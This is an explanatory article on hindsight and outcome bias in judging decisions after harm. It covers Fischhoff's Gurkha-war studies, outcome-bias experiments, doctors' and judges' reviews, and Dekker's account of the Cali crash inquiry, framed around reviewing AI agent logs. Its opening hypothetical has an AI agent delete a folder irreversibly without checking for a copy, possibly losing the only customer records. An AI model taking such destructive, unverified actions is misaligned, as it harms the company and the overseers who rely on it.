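# Hindsight and outcome bias in reviewing complete records after harm

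## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable or inevitable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to give a decision's outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. Psychologists demonstrated hindsight bias in the 1970s and outcome bias in the 1980s, mostly by giving people short written stories and varying the ending. Both biases can affect any judgement made after harm, whether in a courtroom, a hospital or an accident inquiry. They can now also affect judgements about AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools, and which can leave a nearly complete record of what they did.

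An invented case helps distinguish the two biases. A company uses an AI agent to tidy its file storage. One night the agent finds a folder named "cust_old_2", labeled "unused". According to the storage system, nobody has opened it for fourteen months. In its written reasoning, the agent cites the label, the lack of recent use, and a company policy that allows deletion. It then deletes the folder without checking whether a copy exists elsewhere.

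All of this goes into the agent's log, the stored record of its inputs, its actions, the results its tools return and, if the company keeps it, its written reasoning. Researchers call this reasoning, which a model writes before it acts or answers, its chain of thought. The agent's supervisor is the engineer who was responsible for it while it was acting. A reviewer is any person or other AI model that judges the log afterward.

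The story could end with no harm done because the folder held junk, or with the loss of the only copy of the company's customer records. The logs would be identical up to the moment of deletion.

Suppose reviewers are randomly split into two groups, one told of the harmless ending and the other told of the loss. Both groups estimate, from the log up to the deletion, how likely it was that the folder held something the company needed. This question is about foreseeability, which is how likely a harm was, and how far anyone could anticipate it, given the information available at the time of the decision. If the first group answers 5% on average and the second answers 30%, the second group shows hindsight bias, because both groups had the same information about the folder before it was deleted.

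The second question is whether the deletion was a sound decision, given what the agent knew and could have found out at the time. To rule out hindsight bias, suppose a company audit had found that one in twenty folders with this label and history still mattered, and every reviewer accepts 5% as the risk. If reviewers who know of the loss still rate the decision lower than those who don't, a distorted probability cannot be the reason. Knowing about the loss has directly affected their judgment of the decision, which is outcome bias.

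Hindsight bias distorts an estimate of probability, while outcome bias distorts a judgment of a decision. Some psychologists unfortunately use the two names interchangeably. Giving reviewers a reliable figure for the risk would correct their hindsight bias about the record but would not change their outcome bias.

### The Gurkha war and the ending that readers could not ignore

Baruch Fischhoff established hindsight bias in 1975 with experiments he ran for his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He called the effect "creeping determinism". A journal on health care safety later reprinted his article on the experiments as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

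Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on one of four events they were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group read the passage without being told what happened. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group. Since only one outcome could be true, three of these groups read something false. All the students then assigned a probability to each outcome based on the passage, with the four adding up to 100%.

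These are the average answers for the Gurkha war from the English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Readers given no outcome | Readers given this outcome as fact |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, readers who had been told an outcome gave it a higher probability than readers who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It did not matter whether the reported outcome was true, and the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the report raised readers' estimates. Only 2.1% of those told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. The typical reader still thought other outcomes were possible, but rated them less likely than people who had not been told the outcome did.

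Fischhoff himself raised the objection that increasing an estimate after learning the outcome may not be a bias. The news that the Gurkhas won tells a reader something about mountain warfare, and perhaps he should raise his estimate. Nobody can say what the correct probability was for a one-off event, so the first experiment alone cannot show whether readers made an error or learned something.

Fischhoff's second and third experiments tested whether people can set aside an outcome they know. In the second, 80 new students read the passages with an outcome attached and were told to answer as if they did not know it. They still overrated that outcome by 9.2 points on average, which is not reliably less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher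 for it than those who had not. The Gurkha passage showed almost no effect in the second experiment. Readers trying to disregard a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, against 29.4% from people who had not been told the outcome. Fischhoff could think of no reason other than sampling error.

The third experiment comes closest to what a reviewer does. A reviewer who reads the log of the deleted folder and asks what a sensible engineer would have expected that night is guessing what someone who didn't know the outcome would have thought. Fischhoff's students did this badly without realising it.

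### How the ending changes the facts before it

Fischhoff also had readers rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each item in the passage was to the outcome. One item was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who were not given an outcome rated it 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Presumably the readers who believed in a British victory saw an army learning its lesson, while those who believed in a Gurkha victory saw little significance in the item.

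His main explanation builds on this. When people hear how a story ends, they fit the ending and the earlier facts into an account that makes sense, rather than storing the ending as a separate fact. They give some earlier facts more weight and others less. The outcome then fits the situation well because they have adjusted their view of the situation to match it, and other endings become hard to imagine. The adjustment takes no effort, so people do not notice it and do not know what to correct for when told to ignore the outcome.

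Fischhoff considered rival explanations. People might start from 100% for the event they know happened and then adjust downwards too little. Or they might reason backwards from the ending and miss the points at which things could have gone another way. He preferred the account based on fitting the facts together because it best explained why people underestimate the effect, but this is fairly indirect support. Better evidence came later, when other experimenters added a sentence to a passage like Fischhoff's. Hindsight bias did not appear when the sentence attributed the result to chance, such as a sudden downpour in the middle of the dry season, but it was as strong as usual when the sentence attributed the result to the troops' discipline. Discipline gives readers a reason to reinterpret what came before, whereas a freak storm does not.

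The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had noticed the same thing in her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Fischhoff quotes her: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In the case of the deleted folder, the signal would be its name, "cust_old_2". A reviewer who knows that nothing happened will probably pass over it as an untidy label, while one who knows about the lost records is likely to stop at "cust" and wonder how anyone could have missed it.

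A later review, *Hindsight bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), divided the bias into three parts. The Association for Psychological Science explained each in everyday terms in a press release on the article, *'I Knew It All Along…Didn't I?'* Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier opinion ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the event was bound to occur ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have seen the event coming. This belief can be badly wrong about how foreseeable the event was.

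The parts of hindsight bias can occur separately. Fischhoff's passages tested judgements of likelihood rather than memory, since his readers had no earlier opinion to misremember. He and Ruth Beyth studied memory using President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

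A log can correct only this last kind of error. If the supervisor of the storage agent comes to believe that she had always distrusted the "unused" labels, the log may contain the message in which she approved the clean-up without comment. That message shows what she said, but a reviewer who knows the outcome must still judge from the evidence whether the loss was bound to happen and whether a careful person would have seen it coming. This follows from the definitions; none of the experiments described here gave participants a log. Roese and Vohs also raise the possibility that new technologies for visualising and understanding data could make hindsight bias worse, which should concern designers of log viewers.

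### Good decisions with bad endings

Fischhoff's work leaves open how people judge a decision when the probabilities are not in dispute. Baron and Hershey (1988) took up that question in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They noted that it is often reasonable to take outcomes into account. If a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision maker ignored a warning. An experiment that only shows people judging by results therefore does not demonstrate bias. To test for bias, the experiment has to give judges all the relevant information the decision maker had, plus the outcome, so that the outcome provides no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

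In the first of their five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Students gave both versions the same rating in just under half of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the effect.

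Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. One was unsure, and the other seven said no but still showed outcome bias. Four of the eight were confident that they had not taken outcomes into account, but all four had.

Students reading a medical case may suspect that the physician knew more than the story states, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome of the gamble affected ratings even when he declined it. When he took the $200, students rated the choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

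The effects were smaller in Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment. They told students that the physician had no information beyond what the students had, that no more could be found, and that somebody else performed the operation. They also dropped the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should matter. The outcome still shifted ratings by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale and predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.4 points out of 100. Students therefore expected slightly less competence from a physician whose patient had died, even when the reasoning was identical.

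The subjects in the fifth experiment were 111 students in Baron's own course on thinking and decision making, and each saw only one version of a scenario. Another student draws cards for both of them, and a red card wins each of them $20. In the most important version, this student draws first from a "mystery" deck, whose mix of red and black is unknown, and then switches to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. If the first card was red, switching is a mistake, because that card is a reason to think the mystery deck is rich in red. If it was black, switching is sensible. So the student who loses has chosen better than the student who wins. Yet the subjects showed outcome bias. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let this student decide for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

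Baron and Hershey suspected that outcome bias arises through a mechanism like Fischhoff's, in which a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. They tested this by having students rate the importance of each argument, and found the expected pattern for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests. They could not explain the discrepancy and concluded that attention accounts for at most part of the bias. People may also overuse a decent rule of thumb, that bad results come from bad decisions. A few students seemed to believe that luck is a personal trait, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

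### How large are the effects, and do they replicate?

An early meta-analysis of hindsight bias, which pooled the experiments up to 1991, found an average effect equal to a correlation of 0.17. Psychologists more often report such effects as *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. This effect is small, but its practical consequence depends on the setting. The same analysis estimated that the share of people who would make a different decision because of the bias ranges from 0% to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome information people receive.

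Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which participants were told to ignore the ending, have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found an average *d* of 0.60 among 890 participants in what they describe as very close replications. This is much larger than the pooled figure. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered direct replication with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgements with and without the outcome. Their exploratory analysis pooling all comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The second failure and the Brazilian study were both about depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent.

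Despite this result, hindsight bias is real, and the evidence for it extends well beyond one set of passages. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, though Fischhoff is not a neutral party. The Brazilian result does show that a brief, neutral story about strangers may produce very little of the bias, so nobody can correct a reviewer's estimate by subtracting the 10.8 points found in 1975.

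Outcome bias has held up better, though it has been tested less. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, again with a plan registered in advance. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could remember and repeat an earlier rating. Participants rated the physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, a *d* of 1.10. When the patient himself made the decision, *d* was 0.77. These effects are large, but they come from one story. No group read the case without an ending, so it is unclear whether success raises the rating or death lowers it.

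Baron and Hershey's students mostly agreed that outcomes should not count, which made it easy to call their ratings errors by their own standards. When Aiyer and colleagues asked the same question, only 44 of about 700 participants said that outcomes should probably or definitely be left out. Those 44 showed the bias anyway, with a *d* of 0.64. Most of the others thought they were right to consider the outcome. They may have been defending a rating they had just given, since the question came after it. But their ratings did not contradict their stated principles, so anyone who calls them biased has to argue that it is wrong to consider the outcome when the case description stated the 8% risk from the start.

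## Do experts and courts show these biases?

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or volunteers judging matters outside their own work. Doctors and judges might do better, because doctors know what good care looks like and judges regularly decide what somebody ought to have foreseen. Researchers have tested both groups in the same way, giving everyone the same case file and changing only the ending.

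### Doctors rating other doctors

In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying closed malpractice claims to find out what had injured the patients and how often poor care had contributed. The project relied on the opinions of independent reviewers. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), recounts how the project's investigators came to examine whether those opinions were biased.

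Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases from the project and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury by replacing a temporary one with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of a case, and none knew the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists had no checklist and relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

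The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they made the opposite change. The severity of the injury reliably affected ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs and had no reliable effect in the other six. Some of the anaesthetists behind the 31-point fall may have switched to "impossible to judge" rather than "less than appropriate".

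This may not be pure outcome bias. A reader of a short case summary could reasonably take permanent brain damage as evidence that the response was slower than the summary describes. Every patient in the study also came to some harm, so the comparison was between bad outcomes and worse ones. Even so, the reviewers of the real claims knew how badly each patient had fared, and the severity of the injury probably influenced their ratings of care.

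*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* reports a more recent experiment, in which case versions had a bad ending, a good ending or no ending. The 191 participants were emergency physicians, general practitioners and trainees, and two-thirds had at least ten years of clinical experience. In three of four cases, they rated the care lower after a bad ending than after a good ending or none. The difference in these three cases therefore came from the bad ending, which Aiyer and colleagues' bypass experiment does not establish.

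In the fourth case, the researchers described excellent care for a patient with a headache, and the ending made no difference. Perhaps a bad ending has little effect on judgments when nobody can find fault with the care, but one case is weak evidence for this.

Another null result comes from a survey in which community physicians read a summary of a malpractice case, with quotations from medical experts on both sides, and said whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected their answers, while changing the patient's symptoms and history affected them a great deal. The outcome may have affected these physicians less than the anaesthetists because they judged one specific action after reading arguments for both sides, whereas the anaesthetists judged the care overall without such arguments. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

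Knowing the outcome can also change how experts read the evidence itself. According to a case commentary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from those who do not. Signs of heart failure and pneumonia on an X-ray are ambiguous enough to allow different readings.

### Was the city negligent before the flood?

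Courts in negligence cases must set aside their knowledge of the outcome, which Fischhoff's students could not do. A defendant is negligent if he failed to take reasonable care, judged by what he knew or should have known before the injury. American courts often use a formula from the judge Learned Hand. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss, then the defendant should have taken the precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*. Accountants can usually work out *B* and *L* after an accident, but hindsight bias distorts estimates of *P*.

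Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on this formula. In it, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour recording by actors and watched slides. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that normally freezes in winter, when there is no traffic. The city must decide whether to pay an operator during the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris jams beneath it and threatens a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring the operator is worth the cost if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

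The evidence was open to argument. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years on the job. A retired inspector claimed boats had broken loose four or five times in his 40 years, but could not recall the occasions.

One group of students heard all this as members of a planning committee, before any decision. The others heard the same witnesses at a trial. In the trial version, the city had decided against hiring an operator, and during the bridge's first winter a barge and blocks of ice had lodged under it and flooded a bakery. Of the 25 students on the planning committee, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. Of the 26 in the ordinary trial, 15 (57.7%) found the city liable for not hiring one. Students at the trial also estimated a higher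 probability of a flood.

Hindsight bias may not have produced the verdicts. Students who found against the city estimated the yearly risk at 17.8% on average, close to the 15.9% average among committee members who wanted the operator. Among those who sided with the city, the averages were 6.5% and 7.0%. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that students may have settled on a verdict first and then picked a number on the right side of 10%. In that case the flood affected their verdict directly, which looks more like outcome bias, and they used the estimate to justify it.

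The two settings also differ in more than knowledge of the outcome, since a trial invites people to assign blame. In a real court the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, but the students at the trial received no instruction about this, which may have widened the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that a real defendant faces the same switch from planning to trial and will be harmed by it, whatever causes the gap.

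### Therapists and violent patients

In the *Tarasoff* case, a California court ruled that a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous must take steps to protect the potential victims. Labine and Labine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, gave 297 community residents written accounts of therapists treating such patients. Some residents read that the patient became violent, some read that he did not, and the rest were not told the outcome. Those who read that he became violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent. These lay people were applying a professional standard that most had presumably never encountered.

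*Hindsight bias among psychiatrists* presented 235 psychiatrists with cases in which a psychiatrist had released a patient with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Half of them learned that a suicide or homicide followed. This knowledge affected their estimates of how likely the violence had been, but not their judgements of whether the treating psychiatrist had met the standard of care. The researchers called this "a somewhat reassuring result", according to the news report *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*. They also found signs that members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, who specialise in legal cases, were less prone to hindsight bias.

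Professional loyalty could explain why the psychiatrists did not condemn their colleagues, although it did not stop the anaesthetists from condemning theirs. Psychiatrists may also accept that some patients will kill themselves despite competent care, and so not treat a death by itself as a sign of a mistake. The study may also have missed a small effect on negligence judgements, because it compared two halves of a sample of 235 and could detect only a fairly large difference.

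### Sitting judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 US federal magistrate judges on five common errors of reasoning, including hindsight bias. All five affected the judges. The judges did somewhat better than lay people on two of the errors, but not on hindsight bias.

The hindsight problem came from a real case in which a prisoner without a lawyer sued over his medical treatment, although a court had already dismissed similar claims from him. The trial court dismissed the new suit and, as a penalty, ordered him to get the chief judge's permission before filing any more. He appealed. The researchers told each participating judge one of three endings: the appeal court had upheld the penalty, cancelled it, or called for a milder one. Each judge then chose which ending they thought had been most likely on the facts.

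| Ending the judges were told | Chose "milder penalty" | Chose "upheld" | Chose "cancelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder penalty (57 judges) | 38.6% | 40.4% | 21.1% |
| Upheld (54 judges) | 7.4% | 81.5% | 11.1% |
| Cancelled (54 judges) | 20.4% | 27.8% | 51.9% |

If knowing the ending had made no difference, all three groups would have divided their choices the same way, and the shares choosing the ending they were told would add up to about 100%. They add up to 172%. Fischhoff's worry about learning applies here too, because trial judges can learn something from a ruling about how appeal courts think, and some of them may reasonably have changed their minds about that. But the judges were asked which result had been likely on the facts of the case, and a single ruling should not change their answers this much.

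The same three researchers expected to find hindsight bias in decisions about police searches, but did not. American police may generally search a car only if they have probable cause, meaning adequate grounds to expect evidence of a crime. A judge may decide whether they have it before the search, when an officer asks for a warrant, or afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude what the officer found. The legal standard is the same in both cases.

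In one experiment, judges read about an officer outside a rock concert who smells what he believes to be burnt methamphetamine near a parked car and sees eye drops, a map and empty beer cans inside. Of the judges asked to issue a warrant, 23.9% found probable cause. Other judges read that the officer had searched the boot without a warrant and discovered ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that day. Of these judges, 27.7% found probable cause. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

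*Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Like the psychiatrists, the judges showed hindsight bias in their probability estimates but not in their professional verdicts. Knowing what a search found distorted their estimates of how likely it had been to succeed, but they made similar rulings before and after the search.

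Lay people do worse on the same kind of question. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an earlier experiment in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Both groups were more sympathetic to the person searched when the police had found nothing.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, suggest that judges decide probable cause by consulting case law rather than by estimating a probability. There are many precedents on searches, and trial judges know them well. A judge who asks whether a smell and some beer cans meet the test in earlier cases has no obvious reason to consider the murder weapon. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them, and the experiments did not vary how much case law was available.

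If the explanation is right, judges should do badly on legal questions about foreseeability, such as negligence, because they cannot avoid the distorted estimate. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) found that hindsight did bias judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. However, the economist Kip Viscusi found little sign of hindsight bias among judges attending a conference on law and economics. Judges who choose to attend such a conference are probably more comfortable with probabilities than most.

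### Auditors

Auditors have long complained of being judged in hindsight, since people tend to examine an audit only after the client has collapsed. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an experiment on evaluating auditors' decisions, by Anderson and colleagues (1993), as evidence that judges have trouble ignoring later events.

Mark Peecher and David Piercey (2008), in *Judging Audit Quality in Light of Adverse Outcomes*, found that the bias can also reverse. They compared people's judgements with the probability of negligence given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule gives the outcome the weight it deserves. People were too harsh on auditors when this probability was low, and too lenient when it was high. The leniency would not show up in an experiment like Caplan's, which has no correct answer to compare the ratings with. A reviewer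 who tries to disregard a bad outcome could therefore excuse someone who was probably careless.

### Do legal rules against hindsight change verdicts?

Courts have long recognised the problem. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge a police officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, and not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The Court did not explain how judges and jurors should set hindsight aside.

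Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment tested a fairly similar instruction, although not in a police case. The judge on the recording told the students to assess the probability of the flood on the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now". The gap between 24% and 57.7% appeared despite this instruction. Another 25 students heard the judge also remind them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and ask them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these students, 56% found the city liable.

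So a warning in almost the Supreme Court's words had no measurable effect. The ordinary instruction may have had some effect, but every trial group heard it, so the experiment cannot show how many students would have found the city liable without it. Nobody checked whether the students imagined other outcomes, as the judge had asked. In the experiments where considering other outcomes had helped, participants had to state or write down reasons.

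Another kind of rule keeps information out of the courtroom. In general, a plaintiff in the United States cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs after the accident, since the repairs reflect what the defendant learned from it. A judge can keep such evidence from a jury, but the judge has to know about the evidence to exclude it. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an experiment in which judges took later safety improvements into account in a product liability case even when they knew that the evidence was inadmissible.

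In another experiment they describe, 49% of judges convicted the defendant in an invented sexual assault trial. Other judges also read a remark about the accuser's sexual habits. Most of them correctly ruled it inadmissible, but it still influenced their verdicts, and only 20% of this group convicted.

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that company directors made a decision in good faith, on adequate information, and in the honest belief that it served the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, the court does not ask whether the decision was wise, so a judge does not have to set aside the knowledge that a merger lost billions. The rule very probably changes verdicts, because it removes the question that hindsight would distort. This conclusion is based on how the rule works, not on an experiment. The rule also protects directors who made an honest but foolish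 decision. Some bias could still affect whether the court finds the presumption rebutted, for instance if a huge loss makes the directors' research look inadequate.

Courts do not apply protections against hindsight bias consistently. Legal scholars have argued that judges adapted to the bias in some fields but seem to have been misled by it in others, such as the law of trusts. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, calls the handling of outcome information "scattershot" and identifies four areas of law in which courts have disagreed about whether such information is relevant.

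### How much does expertise help outside the laboratory?

Years of practice do not seem to protect experts from these biases. Most of the doctors who marked down care after a bad outcome had more than ten years of experience. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that judges' general reliance on intuition does not decrease with experience or specialisation, and that judges who hear many patent cases may even acquire new mental shortcuts. In the studies of searches and psychiatric care, a familiar standard probably helped, because experts could apply it without estimating the chance of harm. An expert asked for a general opinion of someone's care has no such standard, and an expert asked how foreseeable the harm was has to estimate its chance, which is the judgement that hindsight distorts.

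All of these results come from people reading or hearing invented or edited cases, usually for less than an hour. Real investigations can last months, investigators can ask for more evidence, and a defendant's lawyer will argue the other side as forcefully as possible. Judges presumably take more care when someone's liberty depends on the answer than when they fill in a questionnaire at a conference. Juries also deliberate, and Kamin and Rachlinski could not show whether deliberation reduces the bias. They point out, though, that most lawsuits settle, so individual lawyers and their clients decide most claims by estimating what a court would do.

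The experiments may also understate the problem. Every participant received a finished file, identical except for the ending. A real investigator assembles the file after learning of the harm, and the harm affects which documents she requests and which witnesses she calls. An experiment that holds the file constant cannot detect this effect.

Real verdicts cannot easily settle whether courts show these biases. They lack a comparison group, since nobody sues a city over a bridge that did not cause a flood. Records of actual decisions can mislead in other ways too. In a well-known study, Israeli parole judges granted about 69% of requests at the start of the day and fewer than 20% just before lunch, which many readers took as a sign that hungry judges are harsher. It later emerged that prisoners with lawyers, who succeed twice as often, had their cases heard first in each session. The legal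 article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* is right to warn against premature conclusions. Rachlinski and Wistrich know of no study that gives a usable estimate of how many real cases judges' errors affect.

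## How can a complete record mislead an investigator?

Outside the laboratory, investigators put the file together themselves, already knowing about the harm. Since the 1990s, several researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and complex systems, have argued that this knowledge distorts even thorough accident reports. They include David Woods of Ohio State University; Richard Cook, who worked in anaesthesia at the University of Chicago; and Sidney Dekker, who did much of this work at Linköping University in Sweden.

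They rely on experiments such as those by Fischhoff, Baron and Hershey, and Caplan and colleagues for the claim that knowing the outcome distorts judgement. They base their own account of how the distortion gets into an investigation on accident reports and studies of people at work rather than controlled tests.

Dekker's (2002) *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* contrasts two views of human error. On the old view, the system is basically safe, unreliable people cause most accidents, and the remedy is to select, train and discipline them better or replace them with machines. On the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere, such as confusing instruments or conflicting goals, so investigators should start from the error and look for what led to it.

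The new view goes back to the 1940s. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe investigations of military air crashes that blamed the pilots. The investigators could show that the aircraft was flyable and that the pilot had the data he needed. Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots used their cockpits. They found that pilots fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of the way these were laid out, especially when the pilots were busy. The pilots usually noticed the mistake in time. Unlike dismissing the pilots who crashed, changing the displays and controls changed how pilots performed.

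### The investigator outside the tunnel

In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), Dekker pictures an accident as a winding tunnel. The people involved are inside and can see only what is near them. The investigator, whom Dekker calls a retrospective outsider, stands outside and can see every bend and the exit. She knows the outcome, which signs turned out to matter, and the true state of the machine at each moment. The people inside did not know the outcome and were often wrong about the rest.

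Technical language can hide the difference between what an investigator knows now and what a crew understood at the time. Investigators often write that a crew suffered a "loss of situation awareness". Dekker argues that this phrase only names the difference and doesn't explain it.

### The Cali crash

Dekker's main example is an American Airlines flight from Miami that crashed near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995. It had left almost two hours late. As it approached Cali in the dark, the controller offered the pilots a different runway, which they could reach by flying straight in. They accepted, which left them little time to descend and prepare. One of them then typed "R" into the flight computer as the new point to fly to. On his chart, that letter identified a radio beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected a beacon near Bogotá that used the same letter. The aircraft turned left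 towards the mountains and hit one a few minutes later, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

An investigator who works back from the crash soon finds points at which the pilots could have avoided it. They could have refused the new runway, or checked the computer entry before executing it. These are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different, and they easily turn into claims about what the pilots should have done. Dekker does not dispute that they are true, but he objects that they do not explain anything. Saying that the pilots should have refused the runway does not explain why two experienced pilots accepted it.

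Counterfactuals also make an evening of overlapping tasks look like a series of distinct decisions, each of which the pilots got wrong. To the pilots, accepting a shorter approach was probably a small adjustment to a flight that was going normally, rather than a distinct decision. Dekker accepts that counterfactuals are useful for finding precautions. For example, a rule against late runway changes might well prevent a future crash, whatever reasons these pilots had for accepting one.

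The Colombian investigators gave haste as the reason. At 21:26 the captain had asked the first officer to "keep the speed up in the descent". More than ten minutes later, in a four-second exchange, the captain asked whether the first officer would like to fly straight in, and he replied that they would "have to scramble to get down" but could do it. Dekker writes that the investigators cherry-picked the recording for remarks that suited their explanation. Each remark had its own context, and a great deal happened between the two.

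Dekker has a point about the first remark, since captains running late presumably often ask for more speed on flights where nothing goes wrong. But "scramble to get down" is good evidence that the first officer felt short of time when he accepted the runway, so Dekker goes too far when he dismisses the findings about haste as tautologies.

The investigators also compared the pilots' behaviour with the rules and noted that one pilot had executed the computer entry without verifying it or getting the other's approval, contrary to procedures. This was correct, but investigators have months to search, and they can nearly always find a mismatch between what people did and the written rules. Dekker's *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* cites research finding that aircraft mechanics could not complete a third of their jobs if they followed the formal procedures. Workers sometimes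 follow every rule in order to cause disruption without going on strike.

A broken rule helps to explain a crash only if pilots break it less often on flights that land safely. The passage that Dekker quotes from the Cali report does not include this comparison. He adds that where no written rule applies, investigators can still appeal to a general standard such as "good airmanship", which is so vague that they can use it to condemn almost anything.

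Finally, Boeing, which built the aircraft, listed the cockpit signs that it was turning left. The map display would have shown a curved path, another instrument would have shown the aircraft off course, a third would have shown it banking at about 16 degrees, and the heading indicators would have been moving. But the pilots may not have had every sign on the list in front of them. Boeing included the map only "if selected" and a pointer to the Rozo beacon that the crew "may have" had. Boeing also had an interest in showing that its instruments were adequate.

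Dekker was also selective in what he quoted. The Colombian report listed, among the factors that contributed to the crash, that the flight computer and the charts used different names for the same beacons, which is the kind of explanation he asks for. His criticism fits the passages he quotes better than it fits the report as a whole.

### Local rationality

Dekker, Woods and Cook want investigators to ask "why did this make sense to them?" instead of "where did they go wrong?" They base this on what they call local rationality, the principle that an action made sense to the person who took it, given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. At Cali, for example, the pilot typed "R" because his chart gave "R" as the beacon's identifier.

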